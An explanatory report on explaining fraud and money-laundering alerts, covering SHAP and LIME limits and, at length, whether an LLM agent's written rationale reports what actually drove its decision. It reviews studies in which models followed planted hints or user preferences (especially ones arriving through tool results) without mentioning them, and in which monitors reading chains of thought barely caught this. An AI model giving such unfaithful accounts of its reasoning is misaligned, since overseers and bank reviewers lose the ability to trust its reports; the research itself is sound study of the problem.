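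*Knowledge-Integrated Representation Learning for Crypto Anomaly Detection under Extreme Label Scarcity* (Na, Park and colleagues, 2026) argues that a transfer is suspicious because of its place in a wider structure, such as one account scattering money to many others, and that SHAP is "fundamentally unable to encode" this logic. The data were cryptocurrency transactions from January 2020 to December 2024, including scams and services that mix coins to hide their origin. When SHAP was run on a boosted-tree model built with LightGBM, a program similar to XGBoost, the transaction's value, the year and the day of the week were among the strongest features. But a large transfer, the paper argues, could be a legitimate payment by a wealthy customer, the proceeds of a theft or a step in a laundering chain.

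Their own system adds expert knowledge and news context to the model's inputs and explains an alert as a path through known types of crime. A panel of 24 professionals rated its explanations above feature-based ones on two cases.

The SHAP chart does not support so strong a claim. The model used the attributes of individual transactions, and Na and colleagues say that LightGBM does not explicitly model relations or sequences. SHAP could not show a scattering pattern because none of the model's inputs described one. The attribution may still have been perfectly faithful to the model. It may also have been useful, because a fraud model that relies on the calendar year gives reason to check its training data.

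The same paper's accuracy results also suggest that the inputs were at fault. With only 0.01 percent of the labelled data, LightGBM scored 0.78 on F1, a measure that combines missed cases with false alarms. With the extra inputs and no other change, it scored 0.998. A score that close to perfect needs an independent check, particularly since a language model wrote some of the inputs.

A fairer test would give the model a feature such as "number of new accounts paid within a day" and then run SHAP, which could give that feature the largest share. Na and colleagues did not report this test, or SHAP results for the graph neural network they also trained. Part of their objection would still hold if the feature did rank first. A large share for "new accounts paid" would lead the analyst to look for scattered payments, but SHAP returns only one number per feature, so it would not show the accounts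 or the order of the transfers, which an investigator needs. In Pousette and Rosendal's graph model, by contrast, the pattern did influence the score, but the chart could list its influence under the customer's own features.

### Guessing the model's behaviour from its attributions

An analyst may also want to know how the score would respond to a small change, such as slightly lower cash deposits next month. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines whether an attribution can answer such questions. Its theorem covers methods that are complete, meaning they satisfy local accuracy, and linear. When the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, a linear method gives each feature the share it would get from its own function alone. SHAP has both properties.

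The argument is easiest to follow with one feature. Suppose two models score businesses by monthly cash alone, and the café deposits $30,000.

| | $28,000 | $30,000 (the café) | $32,000 | Background average | Share for cash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Model B | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.60 |

Extra cash raises the café's score under model A and lowers it under model B. Under completeness, cash gets the same share in both models, because the share depends only on the café's score and the background average. Someone who saw only "cash: +0.60" could not tell which model the bank was using.

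Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this is always possible under three conditions. The feature must vary continuously around the case, the background must include values outside that neighbourhood, and the family of models must be flexible enough to take one shape near the case and another further away. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the last condition. For any two behaviours near the case, there are then two models that behave in those ways and have identical attributions. A test based on the attribution alone therefore has to satisfy:

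$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Sensitivity is the chance of detecting a behaviour when the model has it, and specificity is the chance of correctly reporting that it is absent. Both are worst-case values over all models in the family. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, and no such test can beat guessing.

The theorem is about what a user can't learn from an attribution method that satisfies completeness and linearity, as SHAP does. Sarpong and Commey incorrectly summarise it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements.

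To test whether the worst case matters for ordinarily trained models, such as a bank might use, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five of them tabular, including one about credit approval. They tested whether attributions could show if raising a feature would increase the output, and if the output was sensitive to that feature at all. SHAP came close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and other local methods did much better on some of the tabular datasets, though not reliably. They also proved that for one family of very simple curves, the sign of the attribution is wrong for between a quarter and a half of the models. SAS's preference for SHAP over LIME therefore does not hold for every question, since LIME is based on the model's behaviour near the case, which determines the effect of small changes.

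The theorem does not cover every model or attribution method. It does not apply to linear models, because attributions describe them correctly, or to LIME, because LIME is neither complete nor linear in the required sense. The proof covers SHAP computed by intervening, and Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for SHAP computed by conditioning but leave it to later work. Boosted trees do not strictly meet the condition on flexible models, because their output changes in steps and the condition requires sloping lines. This gives a bank little protection, because a step function could still imitate model A or model B quite closely. Attributions are meant to divide the score among the features, and the theorem does not show that they do this incorrectly.

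As a remedy, Bilodeau and colleagues propose querying the model directly. Suppose an output never changes faster than its feature does, and a bank wants to know whether a 5 percent change in one feature can move the output by more than 1 percent. By their formula, five random queries would detect this more than 90 percent of the time, with no false alarms. Testing ten features changed together would take about 20,000 queries. The formula does not apply to boosted trees, because their output jumps at split points. For these models, a bank can list every cash level at which a tree splits, score the café once between each adjacent pair, and draw the exact curve.

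### Two methods, two lists of reasons

Banks that run both SHAP and LIME often get different reasons for the same score. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) were the first to study such disagreement systematically, in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies, of whom 22 almost always used more than one method on a prediction and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all the interviewees thought the raw numbers from different methods were not comparable. They worried instead about differences in which features ranked highest, the order of those features, and whether a feature pushed the output up or down.

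Krishna and colleagues measured how much explanations of the same prediction disagree. Their simplest measure, feature agreement, is the proportion of top features that two explanations share. If SHAP and LIME each list five reasons for an alert and have three in common, feature agreement is 0.6. Across four datasets, six explanation methods and eight models, the methods often disagreed. In a follow-up study, 24 data scientists were asked how they choose between conflicting explanations. In 86 percent of their responses, they described an arbitrary way of choosing, such as using a favourite method, or admitted that they didn't know how to choose.

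SHAP and LIME can disagree without either being wrong, because SHAP compares the café with the background and LIME describes the model near the café. Random sampling adds disagreement that doesn't reflect this difference. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) points out that both methods are approximations with a random element, so a researcher has to measure a method's own noise before attributing a change in its output to another cause.

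Recent tests mostly favour SHAP on stability:

- *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) found SHAP generally more stable than LIME on the datasets it tried, and warned that no method can be expected to win on every dataset and model.
- *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) gave LIME a lower stability score than SHAP throughout, on data about customer churn, consumer credit and staff departures. On the credit data, LIME scored 0.79 for a random forest, which averages many separately built trees, but only 0.65 for XGBoost and 0.64 for LightGBM.
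- *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) found both methods highly unstable for a neural network on two financial datasets, and dropped them from its main analysis.

The last result probably differs because neural networks have no equivalent of TreeSHAP, so SHAP had to approximate. The second is awkward for banks because LIME was least stable on boosted trees, which banks may choose for their accuracy. These tests used credit and business data. There is less evidence on money laundering, and the closest is the mismatch in rankings on Pousette and Rosendal's simulated accounts.

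A bank that uses boosted trees can answer the complaint about noise by keeping the model, the background data and the settings fixed. An examiner who asks for the TreeSHAP attributions three years later will then get the same ones. Two nearly identical cafés can still get quite different explanations if they fall on either side of a split in the trees. But their scores may differ too, in which case the explanations should differ.

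If the background data is poorly chosen, TreeSHAP will return the same misleading reasons every time. Its output also doesn't show whether a little more cash would raise the score, and the bank must still choose whether to compute attributions by intervening on features or conditioning on them.

### The score was only the beginning

*Trade-offs in Financial AI* (Evite, Svetlova and Bucur, 2026) separates the model that makes a prediction from the tools in which staff see and use it, and places most research on explainability at the level of the model. An alert's attribution is still at that level even if the bank's model has features for the pattern of transfers, the attribution shares are calculated exactly against a sensible background, and the analysts know how to read them.

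The agent decided the café's case later, using evidence the scoring model didn't have. The attribution would have been identical if the agent had escalated the alert instead of closing it.

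## Does an agent's written rationale report what moved its decision?

To find out why the agent closed the alert, the bank has to look to the agent's own note, which a language model wrote. How much the bank can learn from the note depends on how and when the model wrote it.

### How a model comes to write its reasons

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. To choose each token, it runs one large calculation over its context (all the text in front of it) that gives every possible next token a probability. Software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the context and runs the calculation again. An agent works the same way but can also use tools. If the model writes a request for the café's customer file, the software fetches the file and adds it to the context. After several rounds, the model writes a disposition and a rationale.

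The model computes the disposition "close" through billions of arithmetic operations, and nothing in the system translates those operations into words. When the model then writes "because the invoice explains the wires", it is again choosing likely tokens for the context. Training makes such sentences sensible and often true, but nothing in the process checks them against the calculation that produced "close". The rationale is therefore a second output of the model, not a record of how it reached the first.

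A bank can have the model write its rationale at different points:

| When the model writes the rationale | What this order allows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Before the disposition | The reasons can influence the disposition | Whether they did, and why the model wrote those reasons |
| After the disposition, in the same session | The model can draw on what it computed while reading the file | Whether it does so or simply justifies a decision it has already made |
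| In a separate call that sees only the outcome | A justification that fits the outcome | How the agent decided |

Most recent models write a long working text, called a chain of thought, before they answer, so many agents give reasons first whether or not the bank asks for them. The written reasons can help cause the disposition only if they come first, but even then there can be other causes. For example, the premium-service tag in the context could make the model more inclined to look for an innocent explanation. The agent's reasoning would then lead it to "close", but it would have reasoned differently without the tag.

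A rationale written after the disposition cannot have caused it. The model already has "close" in its context and writes text that fits that decision. But the internal values it computed while reading the café's file are still available, so the rationale could carry information about the decision that nobody could get from the file alone.

Some systems lose that advantage by passing the disposition to a second model and asking it to write up the case. That model is like a colleague who has to justify someone else's decision. Even if it also received the case file, it would write the same note whether the invoice or the tag had moved the agent's decision.

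Asking a model for an explanation may also influence how it decides, since such requests affect how accurate its predictions are (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026, *From Plausible to Actionable*). If a bank tells its agent to reason aloud during an inspection, the agent may therefore decide slightly differently than it did when it closed the alert.

### Three kinds of claim in one note

Suppose the agent's full note on the café alert reads: "The invoice matches the foreign wires. I compared this summer's cash deposits with last summer's. I closed the alert because the invoice explains the wires and summer trade explains the cash." Each of these three sentences needs a different check.

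| Sentence | Kind of claim | What a reviewer can check it against |
|---|---|---|
| The invoice matches the foreign wires. | About records | The invoice and the account data |
| I compared this summer's cash deposits with last summer's. | About steps taken | The log of the agent's tool calls |
| I closed the alert because the invoice explains the wires and summer trade explains the cash. | About causes | Neither the data nor the log |

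The last sentence is easy to misread because it combines claims about the records with a claim about the agent. A reviewer can compare the dates and totals to confirm that the invoice accounts for the wires. But the word "because" also implies that the agent would have decided differently if the invoice and the season had not explained the activity, and the comparison does not confirm that.

Ordinary software can do much of the checking of records and steps. OpenAI's *AML Analysis with the Agents SDK on Amazon Bedrock* (July 2026), a worked example for programmers, uses an invented importer that takes cash deposits of $9,200, $9,500 and $9,800 in one day and wires $28,200 abroad that afternoon. The language model must put its findings into fixed fields, including the transaction numbers, the cash total and the share of the cash that left by wire. Separate code recalculates the figures, here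 $28,500 and 98.9 percent, and rejects the assessment if any differ. One deliberately faulty version cites transactions that exist in the records but gives the cash total as $50,000. The recalculation catches this error, which a check that only confirmed the transactions existed would miss.

The code lists the agent's tool calls and rejects the assessment if any of three required calls is missing. Before storing a draft SAR, it also confirms that each required call returned an output, so a failed request does not count as a record consulted. The notebook's default run replaces the language model with a prepared answer and simulated tool calls, so it demonstrates the checks but does not measure how often a real agent would pass them. OpenAI says the code does not judge every free-form paraphrase, and it leaves the narrative and the disposition to a qualified reviewer.

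In the café's case, a log would show that the agent had opened the customer file, and therefore that the premium tag had entered its context, but not whether the tag affected the decision. The log still narrows the search, because apart from the agent's instructions and what its model learned in training, only what entered the context can have influenced the decision.

Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Investigator AI*, describe a fuller system, which drafts the narrative part of a SAR. In their early trials with plain prompts, the model invented interactions and transactions even when instructed to add nothing. In the finished design, a separate validation agent compares each draft's amounts, dates, jurisdictions and customer identities with the original data. It also compares the draft with the findings of specialist agents, such as one that assesses country risk, and flags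 anything inconsistent or missing. This could catch the omission of a high-risk country, but it would miss an omitted premium tag unless a specialist agent had reported the tag as a finding.

Six investigators at a financial technology company rated the system's drafts, giving them an average of 3.52 out of 5 for completeness and 3.06 for efficiency. Naik and colleagues convert these scores to 70 and 61 percent, and their conclusion describes the drafts as 70 percent complete and the time saved as around 61 percent. Both figures are opinion scores, and an efficiency rating of 3 out of 5 does not mean that the work took 61 percent less time. The ratings also concern the quality of the drafts, so they are not evidence of whether the chain of thought, which the system displays for transparency, reports what determined its findings.

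A test on money-laundering alerts suggests how far the different checks can diverge. Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026), in *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, used mainly synthetic data, including 20,000 alerts sampled from a model fitted to a bank's records. They compared a language model alone, one that had to cite the numbered records it received, and a third system that added counterfactual checks. They measured how many citations pointed to a real record and how many sentences the cited records supported. They also removed a critical item that the rationale had cited and ran the model again. To pass, the model had to stop citing the item and adjust its reasoning or decision in the expected direction.

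| System | Valid citations | Supported sentences | Passed the removal test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.39 |
| With numbered records | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| With numbered records and counterfactual checks | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.76 |

In the middle row, nearly every citation is valid, yet more than 40% of rationales fail the removal test. A bank that checked only the citations would miss these failures. The improvement in the bottom row is harder to interpret because that system already runs similar tests on its own output, so its score partly reflects that earlier testing.

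### Hints that models used and did not mention

A causal claim is hard to check because nobody knows the true cause. Researchers avoided this problem by planting a cause themselves.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions and asked them to reason step by step before answering. In some prompts they first showed worked examples in which the right answer was always (A). In others they said they thought a particular answer was correct. These hints changed the models' answers, lowering accuracy on 13 hard reasoning tasks by as much as 36 percentage points. The models' explanations gave other reasons for the wrong answers and did not mention the hints.

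Yanda Chen, Benton and colleagues applied the test to reasoning models two years later, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They used six kinds of hint, including a user's stated opinion and an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When a model changed its answer to the hinted one, they checked whether its chain of thought acknowledged the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in 25 percent of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent.

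These tests showed that a model can leave out a cause and still give a fluent explanation. They are a poor guide to how often this happens in ordinary work, because the hints were artificial. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that newer models follow such hints less often, which leaves the tests little to measure.

A more realistic test looks for causes already in the material. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on hiring, loan and university admission decisions. A separate language model read a few applications and suggested attributes that might matter. For each attribute, software made two versions of each application, with and without it, and compared the decisions. The software flagged an attribute if the difference was statistically significant and the tested model had cited the attribute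 in no more than 30 percent of the cases where its decision flipped.

Claude Sonnet 4 approved loan applicants 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence in the file said they belonged to a minority religion. It cited religion in 12.4 percent of the responses where the decision flipped. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it treated the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern in one version and as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the other. A reviewer who saw only one of the two rationales would have taken it for ordinary credit analysis. The premium tag could likewise have affected how seriously the agent took the foreign wires in its note on the café.

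The effects were small, though, and the models often disclosed what influenced them. In 83 percent of the cases where the software did not flag an attribute for a given model, it was because the model had cited the attribute in its reasoning. The models also answered each version of an application only once, so some decisions probably flipped by chance, and in those cases omitting religion from the rationale did not conceal an influence. The evidence shows an effect across the whole set of applications but cannot establish whether there was one on any single application.

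### Can a reader predict the agent's next decision?

Hint tests count the failures of rationales, while Mayne and colleagues ask what a rationale is useful for. They reason that a faithful explanation should reveal a model's criteria and so help a reader better predict what the model will do on similar inputs, a property called simulatability.

In the café example, suppose a reader knows that the agent closed the alert and has to guess what it would do with two altered files, one without the premium tag and one without the invoice. A reader without the agent's note might guess "close" both times, because the files have hardly changed. A reader who trusts the note would guess "close" for the file without the tag and "escalate" for the file without the invoice. The accuracy of each reader's guesses depends on what influenced the agent's decision.

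| What moved the agent | Correct guesses without the note | Correct guesses with the note |
|---|---|---|
| The invoice | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| The invoice and the tag together | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| The tag | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |

Over all three rows, the note raises the number of correct guesses from two to three out of six. Mayne and colleagues express such an improvement as a share of the largest improvement possible:

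$$\text{normalised gain} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

*A* is the proportion of correct predictions, with or without the explanation. Here the gain is (0.50 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or 0.25. A gain of 1 means that readers of the explanation predicted everything correctly, zero means that it did not improve their accuracy, and a negative gain means that it lowered their accuracy. The café's gain is positive even though the note was wrong about everything in the bottom row.

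The experiment tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. The questions came from seven public datasets on topics such as heart disease, staff departures, income, responses to a bank's marketing campaign and moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. Each model gave an answer and an explanation, in random order. Five other language models then predicted that model's answer to a second question, first without the explanation and then with it. The second question was a real case from the same dataset that differed from the original in at most two features. The experiment used 7,000 such pairs of questions.

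Explanations improved prediction for all 18 models. The normalised gain ranged from 11.0 to 36.5 percent, so at the top of that range explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. Accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The results held when the predictors read the models' chains of thought instead of their finished explanations. Because the order of answer and explanation was random, a bank cannot tell from the averages whether to ask for the explanation first.

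Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors got the second answer wrong after reading it. This happened in 15.1 percent of cases for the smallest model, Qwen 3 0.6B, and in roughly 6 to 9 percent for the commercial models they list, including Claude Opus 4.5 (6.4 percent) and GPT-5.2 (7.7 percent).

One of GPT-5.2's failures shows that a misleading explanation can look reasonable. The model had to choose whether to let a car drive on and kill four men or make it swerve and kill four women. It let the car drive on, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would avoid taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. A reader who accepted its explanation would have expected it to let the car drive on again.

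The gain varied by subject, from 6.0 percent on the moral dilemmas to 42.8 percent on a diabetes dataset. Alert review has elements of both, since some closures depend on a matching total and others on whether a customer's behaviour makes sense. The test questions also had a handful of features each, whereas an agent may read hundreds of items about a café. Both points are reasons not to assume a bank would see the same gain, though neither shows whether its gain would be larger or smaller.

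Part of the shortfall arises because models do not always give the same answer to the same input, and no explanation can predict random variation. Mayne and colleagues estimated that the highest achievable gain was 77.8 percent for Qwen3-32B and 91.0 percent for Gemma 3 27B. The actual gains were about 35 percent, so randomness accounts for less than half of the shortfall in both models.

Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer, which resembles having a separate call write up the decision. The gain fell from 35.9 to 31.7 percent for the GPT-5 models and from 30.2 to 28.0 percent for Claude 4.5. The model's own explanation helped more in all five families, and they take this as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. For a bank, it matters at least as much that a capable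 outside model could supply most of what helped the predictors, so a useful rationale need not contain much information that only the deciding model has.

### Doubts about the tests

Herrewijnen and colleagues, who include a researcher at the Dutch police's AI laboratory, are more sceptical. In a July 2026 position paper, they doubt both models' explanations of their own answers and the usual ways of testing those explanations. They argue that a model has no access to the process that produced its answer, that nobody can cleanly separate deciding from explaining, and that models tend to produce coherent justifications even for wrong answers.

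Mayne and colleagues found an advantage for a model's own explanations, which is hard to reconcile with the strong form of the claim about access. The advantage is small, however, and some of it may come from the model having seen its own chain of thought. The Gemma 3 models, which do not write a chain of thought, had the smallest advantage, at 1.7 points.

The criticisms of testing concern three assumptions:

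- Tests assume that a model gives the same answer to the same input. Language models often do not, so one run proves little.
- They assume that similar inputs lead to similar reasoning. A language model may change its answer because of a missing comma.
- They assume that parts of the input contribute independently, so that deleting one part reveals its effect. A language model may fill the gap from general knowledge, or react to the oddness of the altered text.

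These objections apply most strongly to tests that delete information, such as the one Torres and colleagues ran. If a bank removes the invoice from the café's file and the agent escalates, it might do so because the file no longer explains the wires or because the file now oddly refers to a missing document. Mayne and colleagues avoid much of this problem by comparing real cases, in which nothing is missing, and by estimating the effect of randomness for two models. The position paper does not directly address their result, because it sets simulatability aside in a footnote as a concept rooted in faithfulness and plausibility.

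In their position paper, Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest treating a model's explanation as an argument for a person to evaluate. This works fairly well for the café's note. An analyst who reads the invoice, finds that it accounts for the wires and confirms the closure can truthfully record the invoice as a reason for confirming. But the invoice is then the analyst's reason, and the agent's reason is still unknown. This approach also assumes that the analyst would have rejected a bad argument, and Herrewijnen and colleagues cite studies in which people found models' explanations persuasive even when the answers were wrong. They consider such explanations insufficient on their own for fully autonomous, high-stakes decisions.

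### Reasoning models and agents with tools

Most of the experiments so far put everything into a single question, but the café's premium tag reached the agent in a customer file that a tool returned. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this difference matters.

Researchers gave 15 reasoning models contested questions, such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees, along with material that revealed the user's beliefs. This material either summarised the user's views or left the model to infer them from emails, notes or browsing history. The researchers put the same text in either the user's message or a tool result. A separate language model judged whether the answer followed the user's preference and whether the chain of thought recorded a decision to do so.

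Answers followed the preference in 43 to 58 percent of cases, depending on the condition. On all 15 models, the chain of thought recorded the decision less often when the preference came through a tool. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. The chain of thought also recorded the decision less often when the model had to infer the preference. Both conditions apply when an agent fetches a customer file whose commercial tags imply, without stating, how to treat the customer.

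A bank may not be able to solve this with an instruction. Gema and colleagues told models to name the source of every relevant piece of information and explain how it had shaped the answer. The gap between tools and user messages narrowed for seven models and widened for four. For some of the seven, it narrowed mainly because the models became less open about preferences in the user's message. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 points.

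They also gave another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, the transcripts and asked it to spot answers that had adapted to the user. It scored between 0.71 and 0.73, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Seeing the chain of thought improved its score slightly for preferences in user messages, but not detectably for those from tools. A weaker monitoring model improved in both cases but performed worse overall.

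The researchers wrote the single tool call themselves, so the models did not choose what to look up, as a bank's agent would. Language models judged disclosure, and a second judge found more of it for every model but the same pattern. The questions were about opinions, not evidence of crime. The direction of the result is consistent enough to worry a bank, but the percentages apply only to this experiment.

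Agents can also respond less to evidence than their rationales imply. *From Evidence to Action* (2026), which tested ten combinations of model and agent software, found that agents may continue to act when the decisive evidence is missing. They reacted more to a conflicting claim from the person making the request than to missing evidence. The paper measures whether the available evidence supported an action, and does not claim to measure what the agent relied on internally. Still, if an agent would have closed the café's alert without the invoice, the invoice cannot have been its reason for closing it.

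How a bank words its request and reads the reply can also affect the result. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit an input so that their own decision would change. Larger models did this more reliably. When the prompt guided the models with rationales, their edits looked more like the ones people would make but changed the decision less often. A bank that rewrites its instructions until the rationales sound like an experienced analyst's could make them less faithful.

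*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) compared what agents concluded in their reasoning with what they then did. The measured rate of mismatch changed about tenfold depending on whether the software took the last matching phrase as the conclusion or read an explicit decision tag. If the agent reviewing the café's alert wrote "I considered whether to escalate" near the end of a note that closed the alert, a simple phrase search might wrongly record a contradiction. Recording the disposition in a separate field avoids this.

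Banks also use language models to decide whether two records refer to the same person, a task called entity resolution. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) found that the models' explanations for this task were fluent but relatively weak in faithfulness.

Looking inside the model may not help a bank that finds the written reasons unreliable. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested three tools that interpret a model's internal values. They gave an agent a transcript and a proposed change to the prompt, and asked whether the change would alter the model's behaviour. The agent did no better with any of the tools than with the transcript alone. One tool, which describes internal values in ordinary language, often mentioned the relevant ideas, but it stated the causal link in only 0.6 percent of cases where the change did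 affect behaviour.

Their experiments also found causes that few readers would suspect. Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the output of a short computer function in 26 of 30 attempts when the function's two inputs were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed them "a" and "b". A bank's agent might be equally sensitive to the label on a field in the customer file, and would be unlikely to mention the label's influence in a note.

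Karvonen and colleagues trained models on the outcomes of such experiments, and the models became better at predicting whether a given edit would change their response, including on types of prompt they had not trained on. Training them to write open-ended explanations had weaker and mixed results. On this evidence, a bank would learn more by asking an agent trained this way "would you have closed this without the tag?" than by asking why it closed the alert, though it would still have to check the answer.

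### From many notes to one alert

Suppose a bank ran Mayne and colleagues' test on its own agent and found a normalised gain of 30 percent. It could conclude that the agent's notes, taken together, help predict the agent's decisions. Its compliance staff could read a thousand notes to learn which kinds of document the agent tends to accept, and could compare the gain before and after a change of model. But the bank could not conclude that the café's note is 30 percent faithful, or that it is more likely than not to be right about the invoice.

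Mayne and colleagues similarly caution that theirs is an average-case metric, which may not be enough where safety is critical. If 7 percent of an agent's notes were highly misleading, a bank with 10,000 closed alerts would have about 700 such notes and could not identify them by reading. These notes would probably be spread unevenly, because the gain differed sevenfold between datasets. An agent's notes could be reliable about matching invoices but unreliable about customers with a commercial tag.

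The café's note does not mention the tag, but that is only weak evidence that the tag did not matter. Suppose that in 1,000 similar files the tag moved the decision in 100, and that the agent says so in 25 of those, matching the average rate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the hint experiments. Suppose also that it never mentions the tag when the tag made no difference. Then 975 notes do not mention the tag, and in 75 of them it moved the decision. Reading a note that omits the tag therefore lowers the probability that the tag moved the decision only from 10 percent to 7.7 percent.

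A note that cited the tag would be far more informative than one that didn't, because under the same assumptions the tag would have mattered whenever a note cited it. A bank should therefore follow up any awkward reason an agent gives, but should not be much reassured when it gives none.

For this alert, the bank can verify that the invoice is genuine and matches the wires, and that the agent opened the files it claims to have compared. It can also record that the agent gave the invoice as its reason. To record that the invoice actually led to the decision, the bank needs evidence of how the agent behaves on the café's own file, such as the result of a counterfactual re-run, rather than an average over other customers.

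## What happens when SHAP is applied to the language model itself?

SHAP needs only a model that takes in features and returns a number. A bank could therefore apply it to the language model behind its agent and explain the model's answers without relying on the model's own explanations. Researchers have done this mainly to check such explanations, on tasks much simpler than reviewing an alert.

### Turning a prompt into a scoring model

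The bank writes the customer's features as text, such as "cash deposits this month: $30,000" and "new foreign counterparties: yes". It then prompts the model to reply with only the probability that the alert matters. Software changes some of the lines, prompts the model again, and calculates Shapley values from the probabilities, using the same formula as for any other model.

SHAP normally leaves a feature out by replacing it with a value from the background data. The software can do the same with a prompt, or it can delete the feature's line, as *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) does. *llmSHAP* uses the model's answer to a prompt with none of the features as its baseline.

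A language model often gives different answers to the same prompt, which disrupts SHAP's arithmetic. Suppose the café's file has only two features, cash and foreign wires. The model returns 0.10 with neither, 0.25 with only the wires and 0.60 with both. With only the cash, it returns 0.30 on one call and 0.40 on another. SHAP uses the cash-only answer twice, first to measure what cash adds to an empty file and then to measure what the wires add to a file that already has the cash.

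| Answer for "cash alone" | Share for cash | Share for wires | Sum of shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 both times | 0.275 | 0.225 | 0.50 |
| 0.30 the first time, 0.40 the second | 0.275 | 0.175 | 0.45 |
| 0.40 both times | 0.325 | 0.175 | 0.50 |

The shares should add up to 0.50, the gap between 0.10 and 0.60. In the middle row they do not, so the attribution fails the local accuracy check. Naudot and colleagues show that the sum is not guaranteed when the software makes a fresh call each time, but is guaranteed when it stores and reuses each answer. However, the top and bottom rows both pass the check and still give different shares, because the software stored different answers. Naudot and colleagues warn that stored answers can make the model look less random than it is. Averaging several calls for each combination makes the shares more stable, but it takes more computation and does not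 guarantee the sum.

Even with stored answers, an exact calculation needs a separate model call for every combination of features, which soon becomes impractical. The shortcut that needs the fewest calls is to delete each feature once and measure how much the answer changes, but this can give features too much credit. If the model would close the café's alert only when it had both the invoice and the seasonal figures, deleting either one would reverse the decision, so each would get full credit for it.

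*Shapley in Context* (2026) is more optimistic about Shapley values for language models that read financial text. It proves that one version, baseline Shapley values, satisfies a set of axioms based on financial intuition, and it recommends the method for managing the risk of using such models. The proofs concern how these values relate to the model's answers. Researchers still have to test by experiment whether the model's written reasons match those values.

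### Three financial tasks

In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (December 2025), AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues ran such a test on four fairly small open models. The models had to predict whether a Polish company would go bankrupt within a year, whether a borrower would repay a loan, and whether a finance worker in Hong Kong would fail to renew a licence within a month. They received each case as a list of feature names and values, with no worked examples or training on the tasks, and answered with a probability.

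The researchers computed SHAP values for 250 cases from each dataset, using five typical cases as the background. They then correlated each numeric feature's SHAP values with the feature's own values. They counted a correlation above 0.1 as a positive impact, one below −0.1 as negative, and anything in between as neutral. Separately, they gave each model the task and the name of one feature and asked whether that feature's impact would be positive, neutral or negative. They asked once for the label alone and once for the label with a short explanation.

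The table gives each model's accuracy as ROC-AUC, the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing scores 0.5. The last two columns give the share of features for which the model's label matched the SHAP label, averaged over the three tasks.

| Model | Bankruptcy | Loan repayment | Licence expiration | Agreement, label only | Agreement, with explanation |
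|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.641 | 0.669 | 0.601 | 50.0% | 57.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.524 | 0.616 | 0.439 | 45.6% | 47.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.630 | 0.591 | 0.433 | 25.0% | 29.4% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.624 | 0.651 | 0.573 | 28.9% | 37.2% |

On single tasks, agreement with SHAP ran from 15 percent for Qwen on bankruptcy to 67 percent for Gemma on loans. Over all models and tasks there were 188 comparisons, so picking among the three labels at random would produce about 63 matches. The models produced 69 with labels alone and 78 when they also wrote an explanation. On the bankruptcy data, the self-explanations of Qwen and Mistral were wrong even about the feature that mattered most, labelling its impact positive although the models' predictions fell sharply as it rose.

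The models were poor at the tasks. AlMarri and colleagues describe their performance as consistently above chance, but Llama and Qwen both scored below 0.5 on licences. Low accuracy does not excuse the self-explanations, because a model can correctly report the reasons for a wrong answer, but it does make the result hard to apply to a better model. When asked about a feature by name, a model probably answers from general financial knowledge, for example that heavy debt makes bankruptcy more likely. If a model predicts bankruptcy well, its predictions will usually follow the same knowledge, so its labels would match its SHAP values even if it had no insight into itself. A stronger model could therefore do much better on this test without explaining itself any better. The four models fit that account only loosely. Gemma was the most accurate and had the highest agreement between labels and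 SHAP values, but Llama was the least accurate on average and came second on agreement.

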